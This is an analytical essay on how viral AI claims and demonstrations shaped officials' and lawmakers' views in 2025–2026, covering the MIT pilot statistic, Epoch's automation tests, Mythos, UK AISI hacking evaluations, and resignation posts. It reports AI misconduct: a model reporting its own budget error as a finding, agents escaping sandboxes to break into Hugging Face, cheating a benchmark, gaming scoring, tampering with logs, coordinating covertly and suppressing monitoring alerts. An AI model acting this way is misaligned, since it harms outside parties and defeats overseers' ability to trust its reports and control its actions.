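The corrected figure of a quarter is even less certain. If 20% of the 52 organisations ran a pilot, that is about ten pilots, and three successes in ten give an interval from 11% to 60%. Wiblin's arithmetic correctly describes what the report found, but the sample is too small to justify replacing "95% of pilots fail" with "25% of pilots succeed" as a fact about business. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals, because they assume that the organisations were a random sample, and executives who agree to talk to researchers about AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually frustrated.

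Other figures in the same report would have supported a very different headline. About 83% of pilots of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT led to full use, and employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. MIT NANDA gives these results less weight because such tools mainly help individuals, and the benefits don't show up in company profits.

Wiblin also simplifies the report in one respect. He emphasises that the main obstacle to wider use was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools, which would make the failures look like a problem with companies rather than with AI. But concerns about the quality of the models ranked second among the obstacles.

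A few dozen interviews became a famous statistic in several small steps. The researchers reported the results in percentages, which hid how few companies were behind the smallest one. Fortune then described the result as a share of pilots instead of a share of organisations. After that, other outlets could cite "an MIT study" without mentioning interviews. A headline like "Three of 52 companies report success with custom AI tools" would have been more accurate, but few people would have shared it.

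Interests may also have played a part. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing AI agents or related software. The report recommends agents that learn and remember to fix the failures, and it names NANDA itself as a promising approach. Wiblin criticises the report for not disclosing this conflict. 80,000 Hours also has a stake in the argument, since it encourages people to work on the risks of powerful AI, which matter less if AI doesn't work. Readers can check the division without trusting either side.

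### Effects on share prices and policy

Wiblin says in the video that the 95% claim contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, but he gives no share prices or times to support this. A fall soon after the article came out wouldn't show that the claim contributed, because many things affect share prices. A better test would compare the share prices of companies that depend heavily on AI with those of similar companies that don't, in the hours around publication, and check what other news investors received. Without such a test, the effect on share prices is plausible but unproven. Wiblin also says that tens of millions of people remember the claim, but gives no source.

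The effect on policy is even harder to establish. The Hill covers Congress, so some legislators and their staff probably saw the 95% figure, but that doesn't show that they believed it or that it changed a vote. Good evidence of an effect might be a hearing in which members used the figure to argue for or against a bill, or a poll of the same people's views on what AI can do, taken before and after August 2025. The accounts of the two claims describe how widely the claims spread and what was wrong with them, but include no such evidence.

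The 95% claim could still influence officials. In the survey experiments, large effects persuaded local officials almost regardless of the method behind them, and 95% is a very large effect with a famous university's name attached. The figure also lasted, although people in memory experiments usually forgot statistics faster than stories. Constant repetition and the simple message of a single number may have helped.

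It is difficult to predict which policies people will favour if they believe AI fails. A legislator who thinks that AI rarely works may see no need to prepare for job losses or dangerous capabilities. Another might want stricter rules for companies that sell faulty products, or oppose tax breaks for data centres. Even a poll showing that the public had become more sceptical of AI's abilities wouldn't show whether people wanted more regulation or less.

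The best-documented effect of the "strawberry" example is on research. Fu and colleagues, Rabe and colleagues, and Larni and colleagues all mention it when introducing their work, which includes new benchmarks and a new way to build models. The anecdote was a useful starting point because they went on to measure how often the error happened and tried to find out why. The 95% claim was less useful as a starting point for research because it didn't identify a particular fault that others could reproduce.

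### A failure found by systematic testing

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether six models could do its employees' work. It gave them 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that AI could take over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

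That score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who relied on its report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the rest of the work was good.

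Epoch soon tested newer models. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record on that index earlier in the month. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fail to produce finished work that an employer would accept.

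This result could also mislead people if it went viral. "AI fails 100% of real work tasks" would be accurate by the study's pass mark but would understate what the models can do. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, and work that needs correction can still save time. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task by October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the headline will stay the same while AI takes over more of the work.

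The test is also small and covers one employer. If the 11 tasks in the October round were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that failed all of them could still be able to do up to 24% of that work (the 95% confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/11)). Epoch's staff set the standard for their own jobs, which gives them some reason to be strict. Research and graphic design may be harder to automate than routine office work.

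The "strawberry" screenshot wouldn't help a legislator decide whether to fund retraining for office workers, since hardly any office job depends on counting letters. The legislator could learn from the corrected 95% claim that few of the companies interviewed had put custom AI tools into production by mid-2025. But that is weak evidence of what AI can do, because some tools stalled when staff didn't want to use them, and newer models have come out since.

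Epoch's test would be more useful to this legislator because it identifies the models, the kind of work and the standard, and describes weaknesses such as poor judgement about which findings matter. The legislator could ask Epoch to repeat it in six months, or ask a government department to try the same approach on its own paperwork. But the test can't measure how many employers are replacing staff with AI. That would require a survey like MIT NANDA's, but with far more companies, chosen at random, and a clear definition of success.

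## What viral demonstrations and warnings of AI danger changed

Claims that AI is dangerous are often harder to check than claims that it fails. Anyone could ask a chatbot how many r's are in "strawberry", but few people could try the hacking model that Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026, and nobody can repeat the break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out that July. Officials often had to respond before independent evidence existed. Test results published a week after a decision can't have influenced it unless someone shared them privately beforehand.

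### Two stories from 2023

In March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut posted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry without being programmed to. He described no test that showed this, but warned, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect.

Murphy was wrong to suggest that ChatGPT had decided to learn anything, since OpenAI had trained it on huge amounts of text, some of it about chemistry. But nobody had programmed chemistry into it, and later models surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas of the subject. The post still wasn't good evidence of what ChatGPT could do in 2023, because Murphy had no measurement of its abilities and readers couldn't have told a real ability from a misunderstanding.

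The other story came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force. In May 2023 he told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked its operator for forbidding some of the strikes. News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

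A thought experiment is no evidence of how often AI systems behave this way, because someone is equally likely to invent it whether they do or not. The drone story alone gave people who believed it in 2023 no good reason to expect that real AI agents would break rules to get a better score, though agents did so three years later.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public yet. It gave about 40 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could first find and repair weaknesses in important software. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos could, when a user told it to, find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities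 in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also said that engineers with no security training had asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The company said it hadn't trained the model specifically to do this, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

When Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, developers had repaired fewer than 1% of them, and publishing the details of the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic therefore held most of the evidence for its own claim, and outsiders could check very little of it on the day of the announcement.

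That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the possible risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. None of Anthropic's examples was about a bank in particular. The closest was a browser flaw that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Warning the banks was still reasonable, because they use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else.

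The meeting may have been less dramatic than "summons" suggests, because many of the executives were already in Washington for a lobby group's meeting. Even if officials had thought there was only a 5% chance that Anthropic's claims were right, a warning would still have been worth an hour of five bankers' time.

The meeting took place on the day of the announcement, so it can't have been a response to viral posts about Mythos. But Anthropic had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials beforehand. Sullivan & Cromwell wrote in a memo that the meeting was "undoubtedly" a reflection of those discussions. That is plausible, but the only evidence in the memo is the timing. Officials might have acted on a private briefing, test results, Anthropic's reputation or the fact that a company was holding back a product it could have sold.

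Concern spread quickly to officials who had much less information. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. The following week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, expecting to focus on the Middle East, private credit and government debt. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Mythos dominated the discussions instead. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us".

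Most of the European regulators had not been able to test the model. One European bank executive said, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," but added that it was too early to know. This is some evidence that Anthropic's announcement and the American response were enough to alarm officials without a demonstration. People can also treat another group's reaction as evidence. For example, a European regulator who heard that the US Treasury had called in the banks could reasonably assume the Treasury knew something, whether or not it did.

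Members of Congress were also worried. Many of them brought up Anthropic's disclosures at a House subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Crane later visited the NCITE exhibition of jailbroken models. Anyone who interviewed him only after that visit might have attributed his fear to the exhibition, though he had already expressed it in April.

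| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main public evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos; Treasury meeting with bank chiefs | Anthropic's own tests |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada meets major banks | Anthropic's own tests |
| By 14 April | UK AI Security Institute publishes its first tests | Repeated attacks on a simulated network |
| 16 April | House subcommittee roundtable | Anthropic's and the institute's tests |
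| May | Anthropic demonstrates Mythos to a House committee; the institute tests a newer version | The same, with a second simulated network added |
| 1 December | The institute reports on two OpenAI models | Attacks on a better-protected network |

### The sceptics and the first independent test

A week after the announcement, American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* collected several objections. Alex Stamos, of the start-up Corridor, called Anthropic's apocalyptic framing a "marketing schtick". The investor Ramez Naam thought Mythos was a fairly normal release, "advancing capabilities but not bending the curve". Stamos's remark is about the company's motives. Anthropic did have something to gain from a reputation for building very powerful models, but that doesn't make its claims false. Naam's objection is more useful because later tests could prove it right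 or wrong.

The cybersecurity firm Aisle gave the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download, and found that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". So Mythos was not the only model that could understand these flaws. However, Aisle already knew which vulnerabilities to test, and much of the difficulty of hacking is in finding the faulty lines among millions of sound ones. A fair comparison would give the small models the whole program and count false alarms as well as discoveries. Aisle's founder concluded that what matters "is the system, not the model", though as a security business Aisle has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

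The UK's AI Security Institute published the first detailed independent test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Willison (2026) linked to it as a recent publication on 14 April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. The institute first gave Mythos "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

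The institute then tested whether Mythos could string many such steps together. Taking over its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

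The number of complete takeovers is weak evidence that Mythos was better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally likely to finish, all three successes in their 20 attempts would still go to Mythos about 11% of the time (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18). The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it, including those that fail near the end.

The institute had given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. It also acknowledged that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Big banks generally have well-defended systems, so the test supported the warning to them less directly than it would have supported a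 warning to a small company. Mythos also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

Willison thought the institute's findings backed up Anthropic's claims. The findings showed that Mythos was very good at hacking, but not that it could break into every major operating system and browser, because the institute had tested Mythos on its own simulated networks.

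In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so another company had matched the original Mythos's result on this test within about five weeks of the announcement. That supports Naam's view that Mythos wasn't far outside the general trend. But a fast trend gives banks less time to prepare than a single exceptional model that its developer keeps under control.

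### The demonstration to the House

Anthropic's executives demonstrated Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee in May, weeks after the Treasury meeting and the institute's first report. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* quotes a committee aide as saying the demonstration had "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models. The aide's wording implies that someone already held this view before the demonstration.

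Garbarino, the committee's chairman, gave a more vivid account in June. "They told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts," he said, as quoted by the House Committee on Homeland Security. "And it then went and did it." The model also repaired the flaw. In these remarks, Garbarino did not say whose software the bank ran on, what defences it had, how much help the model got or how many times Anthropic had rehearsed the attempt. Someone who heard only this description could easily conclude that Mythos can rob real banks. In its report the previous month, the institute had expressly left open whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

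Garbarino concluded from the demonstration that the government needs models like Mythos to find its own weaknesses before attackers do. He wanted guardrails and government involvement in testing, but didn't want AI development to slow down. His conclusion fits what the members saw, since the model both found the flaw and fixed it. It also suited Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk, a dispute that members asked about at the briefing. If Anthropic had shown only the theft, or if a group that wants to pause AI had given the demonstration, the same members might have favored a different policy.

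Senators Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned about Mythos differently, in a briefing from General Joshua Rudd, who runs the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command. Nobody seems to have asked the senators and the House members the same questions afterwards, so it is hard to compare what they believed.

### A harder test in December

Over the following months, the AI Security Institute built harder networks in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

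GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, which implies a success rate above about 78% under those conditions, with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12)). Mythos had succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts on the easier network, which implied a rate between about 11% and 60%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

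The conditions still favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. The institute's results don't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. But they do answer one doubt about the April tests, that the models might only be finding holes the designers had left for them.

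The day after publication, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience. This time the official warning was tied to a systematic evaluation with published limits, rather than to a developer's announcement. The centre had advised on the design of the test networks, so it knew what the test could and couldn't show.

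Officials who worried in April that AI would soon make serious cyberattacks much easier turned out to be right that attacks would get easier, and probably right about how soon. The December test doesn't show that they judged Mythos correctly, since it involved other models on another network. People who trusted Anthropic's announcement would by now hold much the same view as people who waited for the institute's report. Trusting the announcement would have given them an extra week to prepare, but the same habit would make them more likely to be misled when a company exaggerates.

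### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". During a test, its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

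Nobody had staged this incident as a demonstration, and the company it embarrassed confirmed it, which does not happen with most viral examples. One confirmed case was enough to disprove the belief that AI agents never attack outside systems unless somebody tells them to. It did not show whether one agent had done something very unusual or many agents had done something they were likely to do again.

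On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research groups published technical reports on an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that the attack went on for several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. For the investigation, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

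Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

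These findings changed the meaning of the first report, that an AI agent had hacked a company, which could have described a rare accident or an AI with a grudge. METR's account describes a large group of agents that kept looking for ways to get a better score, which makes the behaviour look less like a fluke of a single run. It also suggests that developers should look closely at how they reward agents and whether agents can communicate.

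The number 1,200 is easy to misread, however. The agents shared discoveries, so they weren't 1,200 independent attempts. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,200 agents would reveal about as much as two independent ones about how often this happens in other tests. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about ten. METR's report is excellent evidence of what happened in one week of July, but estimating how often it would happen again requires other tests with other groups of agents.

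Officials reacted before the investigators had finished. In early August, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices. He is asking a court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and take away profits from the practices he calls risky.

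The break-in clearly led to the lawsuit, since Bonta's investigation began with it. But Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Eighty incidents make a stronger case than one, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tests and agents were involved. The count also rises when a company looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them.

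OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own in late July. But the fact that other companies share the problem is a weak defence, and it makes the problem more worrying.

### A resignation post with 100 million views

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares its reach with that of earlier warnings:

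| Warning | Date | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, criticising its safety culture | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, saying "the world is in peril" | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post was nearly identical to Leike's but got at least 16 times as many views. It got about 100 times as many as Sharma's. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and far better known, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about similar risks. Neither the seniority of the speaker nor the novelty of the argument explains the difference in reach.

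Coxon's post received unusual support from colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Testimony from insiders is evidence of how a company works and what its staff believe, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, since nobody has a test that could confirm a 10% estimate.

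Within about 48 hours of the post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former UK Treasury minister wanted an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development. Lichtenberg also mentions Senator Bernie Sanders, who "has been working" on a bill to pause AI development. That wording suggests that Sanders started before the post and didn't get the idea from it.

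One possible explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. Someone expresses a belief, others repeat it, and the more often people hear it, the more plausible it seems, even though the evidence hasn't changed. A cascade can spread a correct warning as easily as a false one like the drone story, so Coxon's 100 million views are no reason to think he is more or less likely to be right than Sharma.

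Economists study a related process, the information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own judgement and copy others. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning. Each has private information that points to the right answer with probability q, and can see what everyone before them chose. The first person follows their own information. The second does the same if it agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. When the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them even if their own information disagrees, and so should everybody after that. If the first two make different choices, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. The chance that the crowd ends up on the right side is

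[q² + q(1 − q)/2] / [1 − q(1 − q)]

If the first person has a 60% chance of being right (q = 60%), a unanimous crowd of a million has only a 63% chance, because almost everyone in it is copying. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for one person's opinion (60 ÷ 40) and only 1.7 for the whole crowd's (63 ÷ 37). If just 101 people had made up their minds independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

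Lichtenberg mistakenly counts "over 100 million accounts on X" as evidence that opinion has shifted. A post's view count doesn't measure how many people agreed with it. One account can view a post several times, and many people who saw Coxon's post may have disagreed with it or scrolled past.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is that the public had become more hostile to the AI industry. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People worried about their electricity bills may be more willing to hear that AI companies are reckless. Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face also both came between Sharma's post and Coxon's, which may have given some readers better reasons to take the later warning seriously. We can't tell from the jump in views whether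 it came from a cascade, resentment of data centres or a sensible response to new evidence, and all three could have contributed.

### What national security practitioners believe

View counts and quotations don't show what most officials think. The best recent evidence is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Its 111 respondents included civilian officials, military officers and outside experts, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the project.

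The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk of a catastrophe was at or above the level they found acceptable. When asked about the main threats to national security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three.

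The survey's dates limit what its answers can show about viral events. Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili on the timing in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The survey opened on 30 April, about three weeks after the Mythos announcement, and closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agents had already carried out the attack when the survey closed, but the public didn't know, so the results can't reflect it. They might reflect Mythos, but the institute had never run the survey before, so it has no earlier answers to show whether opinions changed after the announcement.

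A second survey would help only if it were designed to detect change. With two separate samples of about 111 people, the 61% figure would have to change by about 18 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking the same people again would detect smaller changes. The researchers could also compare the answers they received before and after events in May and June, such as Anthropic's demonstration, although people who reply early may differ from those who need reminding.

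Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70% of the practitioners who responded to the survey believed AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. In her experience, people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory are less likely to agree. In experiments, novices with AI did much better than those without it at biology problems on a computer, but the laboratory trial found no clear effect. The surveyed practitioners may have known about classified work, been thinking of skilled attackers rather than novices, or been more confident than the published evidence allows.

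### What the House committees cited

A congressional report is a better test of what influences lawmakers, because they have to give their reasons in it. On 29 April 2026, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Many of these models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, alter them and strip their safeguards. One week earlier, NCITE had let members of the House Homeland Security Committee try jailbroken models. The timing alone does not show that the demonstration led to the investigation.

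The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) gives other reasons for the investigation and doesn't mention the demonstration. It cites a White House memo of 23 April accusing mainly Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale, federal tests in which Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives, and an estimate that Chinese models' share of global AI use had grown from 1% to 30% in about a year.

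The chairmen had also distrusted Chinese technology for much longer than a week. In December 2025 they signed a letter asking for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek to be listed as a military company, and in March 2026 a subcommittee held a hearing on Chinese AI and robots. One sentence in the letter to the software company Anysphere warns that models without the original safeguards could reach terrorist organisations, which does resemble what members saw at the laptops. But people in Washington had been making that argument for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the demonstration influenced the letter.

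By July, Garbarino was also concerned about a Chinese model's hacking skills. He told CNBC, in remarks that Slashdot quotes, that "recent reporting" comparing the model with leading American ones was "highly alarming". He had apparently learned of the comparison from the news, not from a demonstration or a test he had read himself.

The committees published their findings on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into the models' origin, their training data, possible copying from American models and how companies acquire them. The report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) lists the committees' sources: documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, internal evaluation records, classified briefings, closed-door roundtables and a joint advisory from three federal agencies. *US companies' use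 of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also mentions hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories.

The foreword cites two assessments and an incident as evidence of the danger of hacking. An American AI developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the same model was the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model.

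On this point the committees cited evaluations and a real attack rather than demonstrations. Some of the evaluations are less independent than others, since an American developer has a commercial interest in warnings about its Chinese competitors. The South Korean case is one incident with no count of failed attacks, but it is better evidence of harm than any demonstration members saw on a laptop, because the attacker got into real banks. It also supports part of Anthropic's warning in April that such capabilities would soon spread to other actors.

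The demonstrations could still have had an influence that citations don't reveal. The foreword explains how dangerous the Zhipu model is by comparing it with Mythos, "an American model deemed too dangerous for general release". That comparison might mean little to a reader who had only seen benchmark scores, but Garbarino had watched Mythos empty bank accounts. A member may have read NIST's assessment because of something frightening seen in May, then cited it because a federal agency is a respectable source. Some demonstrations may also have taken place in the classified briefings or roundtables.

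The public documents don't show which of these possibilities is right, or whether the committees would have made the same recommendations without Mythos. They might have, since the report compares Chinese AI with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, two earlier cases in which members thought Washington had acted too late. Dated drafts of the April letters would help. If a passage about terrorists appeared only after 22 April, it probably came from the NCITE session, but a March draft that already included it would rule that out.

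## How evaluators can correct a misleading impression

When Garbarino described an AI model emptying bank accounts, he left out what defences the bank had and how often the presenters had rehearsed. Anyone who supplies those details later is addressing people who have already formed an opinion. Psychologists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s, mostly with health myths and invented news reports. They find that corrections help, but people who have heard a false claim and its correction still tend to believe the claim more than people who never heard it.

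### What a correction leaves behind

Emotional false stories continue to influence people after a correction, according to *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), an article from the German economics research group ECONtribute. It summarises a series of experiments by Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann. In the main one, reported in *Learning From False Stories* (2026), the economists asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts' ratings were positive for each of four invented companies. Every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely, so someone with no information should have answered 50%.

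For each company, participants saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad. For two of the four companies, the analyst also gave reasons, such as the executives' vision and discipline. Participants knew there was a 50% chance that the verdict was about a different company. They made an estimate, learned whether the verdict applied, and estimated again. If it didn't apply, the right answer was 50% again, but estimates stayed off in the direction of the verdict, by 1.3 percentage points when the analyst had given no reasons and by 4.2 points when the analyst had given them.

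Warning people beforehand that the information was irrelevant didn't remove the effect. In another version, which included this warning, the story still moved people by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the bare verdict. This suggests that a "false" label may not fully protect people who go on to read a forged screenshot.

The effect is small, but nobody had any reason to care about these companies, and a real scandal might have a larger lasting effect. The "statistic" was also only one analyst's opinion, so the experiment doesn't show that people easily discard a false percentage, such as the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. "Emotional" is also a strong word for praise of a management team. Bland stories about offices and products added only 0.9 points to the effect of the bare verdict, which could be chance. The economists conclude that the praise or criticism causes the lasting effect.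 But written stories with praise or criticism had added 2.4 points, and the 1.5-point gap between the two experiments could also be chance (p is about 0.14).

Pooled results from many studies also show that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). One study found some benefit up to two years later. The benefit usually fades, though, as people forget the correction or forget that its source was credible, so evaluators should expect to repeat their corrections.

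*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites less encouraging evidence. Some research suggests that corrections may be 60% less effective for real claims than for ones invented in a laboratory, and a meta-analysis of misinformation about science found no significant effect of correcting it. Viral claims about AI are real claims about a technical subject, so evaluators shouldn't expect corrections to work as well as they do in the laboratory. But few people's political identity depends on how well a chatbot does arithmetic, which may make beliefs about it easier to correct.

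Most of this research is about false claims, but many viral AI examples are genuine. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a close parallel, a 2021 newspaper headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The facts were right, but at the time there was no evidence that the vaccine had caused the death. The story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of that year, and researchers estimate that it harmed attitudes to vaccination far more than posts that fact-checkers had marked as false. Fact-checkers can't call such a headline false, and they can't call a real screenshot false either. To interpret them, readers need to know how many vaccinated people would have died in any two weeks anyway, and how many attempts it took to get the screenshot.

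### How to word a correction

A correction should explain what actually happened. People prefer a complete but wrong explanation to an incomplete one, according to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, so they may hold on to a false claim if nothing replaces it. For example, saying only that no AI robbed a bank would leave listeners wondering where the story came from, so evaluators could explain that an AI agent broke into a copy of a bank's network that testers had built.

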